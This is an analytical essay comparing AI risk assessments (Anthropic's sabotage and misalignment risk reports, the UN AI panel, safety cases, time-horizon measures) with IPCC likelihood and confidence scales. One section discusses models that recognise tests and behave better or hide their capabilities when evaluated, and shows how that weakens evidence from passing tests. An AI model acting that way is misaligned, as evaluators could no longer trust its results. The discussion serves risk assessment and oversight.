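According to Oweke, IPCC assessments take six to seven years and those of its biodiversity counterpart take about three. This leaves time for thousands of reviewers to comment on several drafts, but AI changes too quickly for such a long process. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend lasted, the tasks would become more than 1,000 times longer in six years, even at the slower rate. At these rates, they become three to eight times longer in a single year, so even an annual report is partly out of date before the next one appears.

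The Safety Report came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025. Its statement that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control therefore describes the models of 2025. The UN panel's data ran to May 2026, and Ressa said at the July launch that May already felt like a while ago. The panel can issue short briefs between reports, but Oweke notes that these get less scientific scrutiny.

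A short schedule limits how carefully authors can rate their findings. IPCC teams have years, and some still added confidence terms at the last minute. Forty people with six weeks, meeting mostly online, could not carefully rate every sentence, but they could probably rate the main findings. Spending half an hour on the evidence and agreement for each of 20 findings would take ten hours of meetings.

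Annual reports would also benefit more from fixed terms than the IPCC's reports do. Bengio and colleagues present regular assessment as a way to track changes over time, which readers can do only if terms keep their meanings from one edition to the next. Readers would learn something if a finding moved from "medium" to "high" confidence on a published scale, but not if its wording changed from "could" to "may".

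### Critics of the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that outsiders had no way to check whether the panel had been captured, but did not claim that it had. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It had not published its members' individual interests either. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke.

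Oweke writes that governments did not want to give the role of secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI policy. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. This is hard to avoid because developers hold much of the evidence, but the panel could at least label such evidence. The Safety Report marks many references to AI companies' own publications with an asterisk, which takes little effort and helps readers judge a claim.

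Their complaint that the panel favours frontier AI and catastrophic risks over existing harms is less convincing, because the report has long passages on neglected languages, children's rights, deepfakes and inequality between countries. But the panel did not explain how it chose or ranked its subjects, so it has no good answer to critics who suspect that its members' research interests determined the selection.

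The criticism closest to the IPCC's experience concerns how the report handles disagreement. Tucker and colleagues describe the report as a "smoothed broad consensus" and ask the panel to publish how it weighs evidence, defines consensus, and treats minority views. They also recommend calibrated language for confidence and uncertainty, so that readers can see how strong the evidence is for each competing position. This would go further than most IPCC summaries, which usually give one confidence level for each joint finding. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

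### The 2027 report

The United Nations (2026) has announced that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May. The panel's published plans include consultations, closer work with the scientific community and briefs on particular subjects, but no scale for confidence or likelihood.

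The UN panel could still adopt the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement and try them on the findings it already has. It would not need anyone's permission, because the General Assembly left it to write most of its own rules. IPCC authors, by contrast, need governments to agree to changes in procedure.

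## 2025 to 2026: stating likelihood and confidence in frontier AI assessments

AI developers are as free as the IPCC to define their terms, because no government has to approve the wording of their risk reports. Anthropic, which publishes such reports regularly, has so far rated its risks in ordinary words. Britain's cyber agency uses a published scale for AI threats. Researchers have proposed stricter methods for AI, some of which fill gaps in the IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales.

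### "Very low" in Anthropic's reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), was the first in the company's series of reports. It covers the danger that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. The table shows how Anthropic worded some of its ratings from then on.

| Document | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Sabotage | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
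| Risk report, February 2026 | Sabotage | "Very low but not negligible" |
| | Automated research | "Very low" |
| | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 system card, June 2026 | Misalignment | "Very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
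| Risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment | "Low" |
| | Automated research | "Low", with less confidence than before |

The summary of Anthropic's February report gives no probability for any of its ratings. A footnote does define a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a proportional increase of 50% or more, but the absolute increase depends on the initial probability. A 50% increase would add one percentage point to a 2% chance of catastrophe, but only 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% chance.

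The labels are also so broad that the risk can change while the label stays the same. Anthropic rated the risk from Sonnet 5 "very low" while stating that it had risen. The system card for another model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), describes the risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". A tenfold rise, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, could fit within "very low", and so could a rise of a few per cent.

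The boundary between "very low" and "low" is unclear. The February summary ends by calling all four risks "low", including the three it has just rated "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, says automated research stayed at "low" in August, although the February table rated it "very low".

In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low", for reasons that had little to do with the models themselves. It had discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". With a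 separate scale for confidence, Anthropic could have lowered its confidence and left the likelihood nearly unchanged.

### The UK's probability yardstick

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre states likelihood in its AI threat assessments using the probability yardstick that UK government analysts share. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), it judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" in that period. The last column of the table gives the narrowest IPCC term that covers the same range.

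| Yardstick term | Probability | Narrowest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Extremely unlikely |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | Unlikely |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | None |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% | About as likely as not |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% | More likely than not |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | Likely |
| Almost certain | 95 to 100% | Extremely likely |

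A reader who looks up "unlikely" in the British yardstick learns that the agency saw roughly a 3 in 10 chance of fully automated attacks, which is probably higher than the word alone suggests. "Very low" has no equivalent definition to look up. The yardstick also conflicts with the IPCC scale. A 60% chance counts as "likely" on the yardstick but not on the IPCC scale, so an AI assessment that used the word would have to name its scale.

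The yardstick covers only likelihood, and its lowest term is even broader than the IPCC's. A 1 in 20 chance of a pandemic and a 1 in a million chance both count as a "remote chance". This matters little for everyday cybercrime, but nearly all the risks in Anthropic's reports are at the low end of the scale.

### Likelihood in powers of ten

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that distinguishes more finely among low likelihoods. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but an AI model has no comparable parts and little history of accidents, so assessors estimate a likelihood only to within a power of ten.

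The scale has nine levels. Level 8 covers chances of 1 in 10 and above, level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each lower level covers chances ten times smaller, down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for outcomes less likely than 1 in a trillion, such as a perpetual motion machine. Chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion have no level, which looks like an oversight. The IPCC would describe any outcome at level 6 or below as "exceptionally unlikely".

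An assessment runs as follows:

1. The assessors fix a period, such as one year or five, and describe a chain of events from something the model can do to a harm.
2. They estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it. In a simple case, P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(the misuse causes harm).
3. They place the result on the likelihood scale, and the harm on a severity scale whose six levels run from at least one death to at least 500 million.
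4. They look up the combination in a table, which converts it into a risk level from 0 to 9.
5. If team members differ widely, they compare their reasons and may revise their figures. The team then uses the highest estimate that remains.

The table in the fourth step treats rare catastrophes more sensibly than the grid Novelli and colleagues drew for the EU AI Act. A chance of about 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million of killing 500 million people scores a 6, as does a 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 chance of killing 700. Expected deaths are similar, at 5 to 50 in the first case and 7 to 70 in the second.

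Suppose assessors put the three chances in the second step at 50%, 4% and 10%. Their product is 1 in 500, which is level 6. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 60, which covers parts of levels 5, 6 and 7. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands partly so that assessors would not have to work out such margins. Assessors must log the quality of their evidence and their main assumptions, but the level itself has no confidence rating.

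Using the highest estimate is also questionable. It guards against complacency, but a larger team will tend to report a higher risk simply because it has more members. Reporting the team's best estimate and its range would be clearer, and would let decision-makers choose how cautious to be.

The everyday examples that accompany the levels also need checking. The example for level 6 is rolling a double six three times in a row, but that has a probability of 1 in 46,656, which belongs at level 4. The workbook is an early version still in user testing, so this is easy to fix.

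### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. Anthropic's August argument about misalignment has a similar structure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks it into several claims, one of which is that undetected severe misalignment is "very unlikely", and identifies four further claims that support that one.

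Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how sure a reader could be of the claim at the top. They took one part of a safety case on cyberattacks, which claims that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depends on three smaller claims, to which they gave illustrative probabilities:

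| Smaller claim | The evidence establishes it | The evidence is sound and relevant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They also gave a probability of 0.8 that the three claims together are enough. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. To reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, and this argument is only a small part of a full safety case. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the confidence is zero.

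These results partly reflect the arithmetic. Every additional claim multiplies the total by a number below one, so a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one, and a developer could raise its score by leaving claims out. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The calculation also assumes that every claim is necessary and independent. Two independent monitoring systems that each caught 80% of new attacks would together catch 96%, and a case built on such backups would score much higher. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest claim. In the example, removing the doubt about whether monitoring works would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25, while removing the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 0.20.

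Barrett and colleagues also separate two probabilities that developers tend to merge: the one stated in a claim, such as "the chance of losses above $1 billion is no more than 1%", and a reader's confidence in the argument for that claim. They compare this to a forecaster who expects sun tomorrow and knows how often such forecasts turn out right. Similarly, most of Janzwood's interviewees saw confidence as a judgement of the likelihood.

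To obtain the individual probabilities, they tested a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of a small OpenAI model assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered 100 forecasting questions over up to five rounds and received a summary of each other's answers between rounds. Anyone can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over a meeting of human experts. But copies of one model were trained on the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence.

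Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram that gives the executive who decides on a release separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and numerical confidence. Agreement counts as high only if reviewers with different incentives, such as regulators, have examined the case thoroughly. This definition is better for AI than the IPCC's because it depends on who agrees as well as how many.

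### Risk models and expert estimates

A safety case argues for one conclusion, while a risk model tries to cover the ways things could go wrong. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define a risk model as scenarios plus estimates of their likelihood and harm. They object that developers mostly publish capability scores, which are inputs to a risk model rather than its results.

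Where data are missing, experts estimate each step of a scenario, preferably as a range. Analysts then often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each range thousands of times and records the results. In an invented example, an attack has two steps. Experts think the first succeeds either 10% or 50% of the time and the second either 2% or 20%, and they consider both values equally plausible in each case. The four combinations give overall success rates of 0.2%, 1%, 2% and 10%, which average 3.3%.

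That average assumes the two uncertainties are unrelated. If both depend on how capable the model is, the low values occur together and so do the high ones. That leaves only 0.2% and 10% as possible results, and the average rises to 5.1%. Touzet and colleagues criticise existing attempts to quantify AI risk for overlooking such connections. The full spread is also worth publishing, because a reader who sees only "5.1%" won't know that the risk is probably either much lower or about twice as high.

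### Strength of knowledge ratings

Aven's strength-of-knowledge scheme rates the basis for a probability as strong, moderate or weak. It reached AI evaluation in 2026, when Wilson, Kang and colleagues applied it to language models that screen job applications in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. The paper covers discrimination, but the method would work for other risks.

Wilson and colleagues reanalysed data on how one model ranked equally qualified candidates with names typical of Black and white men. A common rule of thumb treats a selection as discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80% of the other's. By that rule, 55.4% of the selections were discriminatory, with a sampling error range of 54.1 to 56.7%. Under another threshold in use, 66.6%, the figure fell to 20.7%. The huge sample had made the first result look very certain, but the result depended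 on the choice of threshold, which more data could not settle. Wilson and colleagues suggested reporting the whole range, about 20 to 57%, and rated the knowledge behind it as weak, partly because the experiment greatly simplified how companies hire.

Frontier AI tests have the same weakness, because a precise score doesn't tell a developer which score would make an attack feasible.

Wilson and colleagues present their results on an "AI Risk Report Card", which lists the activity, the consequence, its severity, the statistical uncertainty, the strength of knowledge and an overall rating. They rate their example "very high risk" on the basis of moderate harm and high uncertainty, but the criteria in their appendix give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. Since even the card's designers can misapply the overall rating, it may be better to omit it and report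 the other ratings separately.

### A laboratory trial in IPCC form

Two published statements about AI can show what the IPCC's procedure would add. The first comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues (2026). In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, they found that help from AI models made no significant difference to completing a core set of biology tasks. An assessment team following the 2010 guidance note might proceed like this:

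1. **Finding.** The trial's result is a fact about its participants and needs no rating. The team has to rate the broader claim that a policymaker would take from it: that AI models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with practical biology.
2. **Evidence.** A randomised trial in a real laboratory is a strong type of evidence, but there is only one. The team rates the evidence "limited".
3. **Agreement.** A single trial has no other results to agree with, so the team asks specialists. Suppose most accept the result but some doubt that it applies to more patient or better-funded novices. The rating is "medium".
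4. **Confidence.** The note has no explicit rule for limited evidence with medium agreement. "Low confidence" seems reasonable.
5. **Likelihood.** The phrase "no significant difference" doesn't provide one, so the team leaves it out.

The rewritten statement is: "AI models of mid-2025 gave novices little help with core laboratory tasks in biology (low confidence; limited evidence, medium agreement)."

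The last step prevents the common mistake of reading "no significant difference" as proof that AI doesn't help, when the trial may have been too small to tell. In a hypothetical trial of the same size, 8 of 76 people succeed without AI and 12 of 77 succeed with it. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 16, which would more than double it. A team with access to the trial's range could state how likely a doubling was instead of just reporting "low confidence".

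A drawback of the IPCC form is that "low confidence" makes a careful experiment sound poor when the problem is that nobody has repeated it. IPCC authors also tend to drop such findings from their summaries, but a government worried about bioweapons would want this one included.

### A forecast in IPCC form

The second statement is a forecast from the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by the AI Futures Project (2026), a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines. The group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, without a separate confidence rating.

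1. **Outcome.** The date is clear, but "virtually all tasks" needs a test, or people could still disagree in 2028 about whether it had happened.
2. **Evidence.** The group relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is one line of evidence, so the rating is "limited".
3. **Agreement.** Forecasters differ widely, as they did on the related question about faster AI progress in the International AI Safety Report. The rating is "low".
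4. **Confidence and likelihood.** With limited evidence and low agreement, the note allows only those two ratings.

Strictly applied, the procedure would remove the forecast and leave only "limited evidence, low agreement", which is accurate but does not help a government decide whether to prepare for 2028 or 2048. Aven's approach is better here because it would keep the forecast, as in "AI is about as likely as not to beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (35 to 65%; weak knowledge)." The IPCC's term "about as likely as not" fits this range almost exactly, since it covers 33 to 66%. On the UK yardstick, the same range would include parts of "unlikely", "realistic possibility" and "likely", so an analyst would have to give the numbers.

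The second rating matters because a figure around 50% can rest on strong evidence or on almost none, as with the two coins. The range could also describe one shared estimate or several people's different estimates. The AI Futures Project had just shortened its forecasts sharply, which suggests that new evidence could easily move them again. If confidence means resilience to new evidence, as Winsberg uses the term, the rating would have to be low.

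### Findings that expire

Neither rewritten statement indicates how soon it will be out of date. The IPCC scales provide no way to express this, and climate scientists seldom need one, because climate sensitivity will be the same when the next report comes out and only their knowledge of it will have changed. A finding about the AI models in a trial may not hold for the models on sale a year later.

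By December 2026, the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues were about 18 months old. At the doubling rates the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have grown by a factor of 6 to 23 in that time. AI's help with laboratory work may have improved faster or slower. Either way, the trial can no longer support much confidence about current models, though it is still equally good evidence about the models it tested.

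Assessors could deal with this by rating the two claims separately. The claim about mid-2025 models would keep its rating. The rating for the claim about current models would start lower and fall with each major release until someone runs a new trial. In the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors already enter the model's version, the date of access, and whether the assessment covers one version or a whole product line. They could add an event that triggers a review, such as a new model scoring far above the old ones at solving laboratory problems.

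### Few studies, mostly by developers

The IPCC designed its confidence levels for large literatures. If AI assessors used them honestly, "limited evidence" might appear beside almost every finding, and the label would no longer distinguish one risk from another. Readers would still learn something the first time they saw it, since a minister who reads "very low risk" may assume that a great deal of research supports it. Assessors could keep the label useful by also stating the type of evidence, so that readers can tell a single randomised trial from a single test that a developer ran on its own model.

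A harder problem is that developers hold most of the evidence. METR, which questioned the February rating for automated research, had access to some unpublished material. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This is progress, but reviewers still depend on what the company shows them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes how much the company voluntarily revealed in August, assuming it did not silently omit the worst.

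A second scale would help here if the developer stated the likelihood and an outside reviewer rated the evidence for it. In February, readers would have seen "very low" and "limited evidence" side by side, instead of finding METR's doubts in a separate document. But no reviewer would have caught the missing filters on the contractor platforms unless Anthropic had thought to mention those platforms.

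### Models that notice tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or hide its capabilities. Mowshowitz notes that, by one of Anthropic's measures, Opus 4.8 remarked on being tested more often than other recent models did, while another measure showed the opposite.

A model's ability to recognise a test can greatly weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test half the time, and always passes when it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.55%.

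Repeating the test may not strengthen the evidence. A model that always recognised this kind of test would pass a hundred versions of it, and an assessor following the IPCC's 2010 note might record robust evidence and high agreement. In climate science, thermometer readings and ice cores can count as independent lines of evidence because they have different faults. Test results that share one possible fault should count as a single line of evidence. Assessors would need a more specific rule for this than the note provides.

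### Experts who differ by a factor of 100

Experts on catastrophic AI risk can disagree by orders of magnitude, which makes any single figure combining their estimates arbitrary. Suppose half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities, is 1%. The result depends heavily on the formula, and neither figure matches any panelist's estimate.

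"Low agreement" signals that experts disagree but not by how much, since a panel split between 4% and 6% would get the same label. When experts form two camps, an assessor should report both figures and the assumption that separates them. This takes one more line than a confidence level and helps a government see which question to fund research on.

### Very small probabilities

Numerical estimates for unprecedented events can be criticised as mere guesses. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but warn that people give them too much weight, especially when they look precise. The 0.17 from the safety case, for example, looks precise even though its inputs were only illustrations. But an assessor who writes "very low" is also guessing, and nobody can check that guess. Powers of ten are a fair compromise, because they commit the assessor to a rough magnitude without implying more precision.

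They would also fix the weakest part of the IPCC's scale for this purpose, its bottom category of 0 to 1%. But assessors may not be able to tell a 1 in 100,000 risk from a 1 in a million risk. Confidence in the argument behind an estimate also limits how low the estimate can credibly be. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, and reviewers are 95% sure that the case is sound. If it is unsound, they put the chance at 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 20,000, which is about fifty times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so the developer would reduce the estimate more by having outsiders test the argument than by adding another safeguard to the model.

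## 2026: what a burning embers diagram for AI would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a burning embers diagram for AI risk, though one may exist in a report or slide deck that searches miss. Researchers have made charts that colour each AI risk by how much it worries experts, and developers have set capability levels at which they must add safeguards. Nobody has combined the two into a bar showing how one risk grows, partly because AI has no obvious counterpart to temperature for the axis.

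### Heat maps and coloured lines

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts which three areas of AI risk concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% of the experts chose them, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. The chart of the answers runs from red for the most chosen to yellow for the least. These colours resemble those of a burning embers diagram but show popularity rather than level of risk. The rankings by concern and severity also differed, with overreliance on AI eighth by concern and twentieth by severity.

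An interactive chart in MIT's *Delphi findings* comes closer. It plots each risk by severity and likelihood, with a filled marker for the case without additional safeguards and an outlined marker for the case with them. A line between the two shows how much the experts expect those safeguards to help. But both markers cover the same five years, so the chart can't show how the risk would change if models improved faster than the experts assumed.

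*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) put colours on a scale of capability. Its "red line" marks extreme dangers, and a "yellow line" below it gives early warning. Models above the yellow line would need much stricter checks than those under it, which would need only basic testing. The paper left the position of the lines to a scientific consensus that does not yet exist.

### Capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks already contain working thresholds. Karnofsky (2024) describes them as if-then commitments, under which a developer must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, delaying deployment if necessary. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls the "if" condition a key risk indicator, which is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a test score. A second indicator measures the safeguards. For example, a developer might promise that once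 a model can break into a simulated company network, its filters will block 99% of requests for help with such attacks.

Real commitments are usually vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. The IPCC also uses "severe" in its criterion for red, but it attached numbers to the risk levels in its land report.

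A threshold and a colour transition both mark the point on a scale where someone judges that a risk becomes more serious. However, a threshold commits a company to act, while a colour only describes the risk. A threshold also usually concerns the capability of one company's model, whereas an ember shows the risk to the world, including exposure and vulnerability. AIGI (2025), an Oxford research group on AI governance, recommended moving thresholds in that direction by taking account of what users can do and the environment in which they act.

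The third difference is that a threshold is a single point, while a transition covers a range, and one of Anthropic's thresholds shows why this matters. Under the company's policy, it applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, if AI is a plausible cause. METR estimated that the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic wrote in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thinks it already has, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found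 most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

On an ember, Anthropic would fall somewhere in the blended part of the bar, which fairly represents the evidence. But the company still has to decide whether its extra precautions apply, and it can't determine that from a blend.

### Training compute as the axis

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest models of 2025 probably took a few times 10²⁶. Developers rarely publish the figure, so it is uncertain for the newest models. Governments can influence compute through rules on chips and data centres, and some already use it in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

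Compute is a poor guide to harm, however, because it is an input, more like emissions than temperature. The physics linking carbon dioxide to warming stays the same, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given dangerous ability by two-thirds each year, a transition that experts placed at 10²⁶ operations would belong near 10²⁵ two years later.

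### Task length as the axis

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each AI model six times on each task, and fits a curve relating success to the human time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

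There is no reliable current value for the best models. METR has warned since May 2026 that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, its staff reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. In the version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

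*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster interested in the speed of progress can tolerate that, but it is a bigger problem for an ember because its transitions sit at particular values.

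Equal steps on the scale also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A transition that looks wide on this axis might cover very little progress.

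METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon should track harm from cyberattacks better than harm from biological weapons or propaganda. The tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons inside the companies. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, but real break-ins are also messy, so attackers could see a similar shortfall.

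### A composite index as the axis

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI was giving Fable 5.1 a score of 166 by 23 October. The two-point change in Fable 5.1's score equals the gap between the top two models in Lee's ranking. Newer versions of both models now hold the top two places, so the current maximum is probably a little higher.

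An index is harder to exhaust than a single test, because Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as models master old ones. But its link to harm is weak, because better mathematics raises the score without necessarily helping a criminal. Lee's separate figures for software engineering reverse the order of the two models, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and Astra at 164. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

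A measure limited to the relevant skill would be better than any of the three general measures. For cyberattacks, it could be a time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, partly because experts can picture what an hour of a hacker's work involves.

### An illustrative bar for AI-assisted cyberattack

The following bar is an illustration. No panel has produced it, and every criterion, axis value and confidence level in it is invented. The axis, which takes the place of temperature, is the length of cybersecurity task that a model without safeguards completes in half of its attempts. As in the climate diagrams, the colours show only the added risk.

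| Colour | Criterion |
|---|---|
| White | Investigators cannot attribute any additional harm to AI |
| Yellow | Investigators attribute additional harm to AI with at least medium confidence |
| Red | The additional attacks cut off essential services, such as hospitals or electricity, for more than 1 million people a year |
| Purple | They do so for more than 10 million people a year, and defenders often need over a month to restore services |

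Experts would answer this question separately for each colour, following the protocol of the IPCC's land report:

*Suppose that criminals can freely use a model that completes cybersecurity tasks of a given length half the time, and that it has no safeguards against misuse. Companies and public services defend themselves as they did in 2026. At what task length would the additional harm meet the criterion? Give a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate and your reasons.*

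Suppose the panel agrees on two transitions and can't agree on the one to purple:

| Transition | Range | Best estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White to yellow | 1 to 4 hours | 2 hours | Medium |
| Yellow to red | 8 to 60 hours | 20 hours | Low |

The panel has medium confidence in the first transition because it has records of real attacks, though attackers seldom reveal which tools they used. For the second, it has to predict how well hospitals and power companies would cope with attacks they haven't yet faced.

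Measurement error makes the diagram harder to read. If a model's horizon is measured at 16 hours and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the true value lies between about 7 and 37 hours, a range that runs from plain yellow to more red than yellow. The panel could avoid some of this uncertainty by judging named models instead of hours. Experts who have watched a particular model attack a test network can say whether a model like it would cause that much harm. An error in its measured horizon would then move the label on the axis without affecting their judgement.

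### Objections and replies

**AI risk has no single driver.** The UK government's scenarios for AI in 2030 list geopolitics, access, ownership, safety measures and public attitudes alongside capability. Climate risk also has several drivers, which the IPCC handles with separate bars. This works as long as the variable on the axis explains much of the harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks. Developers typically test capabilities for three of them: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, and weapons such as biological ones. The other three, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, depend more on how widely people use AI and how states react, so a bar plotted against capability would explain little.

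**Safeguards and access shift the transitions.** A second bar for models with safeguards would show this, with the transition to red running from perhaps 20 to 150 hours. Each bar needs its own marker, because the most capable models usually have safeguards, while users can strip them from models with downloadable weights. Mantell and Stewart put the best of these open models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. If horizons double every four to seven months, this lag would leave an open model at about 5 to 9 hours when the best closed one reaches 16. In the illustration, each would then be yellow or barely past it on its own bar. The open model would reach 16 hours about half a year later, well into the transition on the bar without safeguards, and a single bar would not show when that happens.

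**Capabilities rise unevenly.** METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could be high on the bar for cyberattacks and low on the bar for biology. Giving each risk its own axis solves this, but readers can then no longer compare every bar by drawing one horizontal line, as they can at 2°C on the climate diagram. Marking the same few models on each bar would restore some of the comparison.

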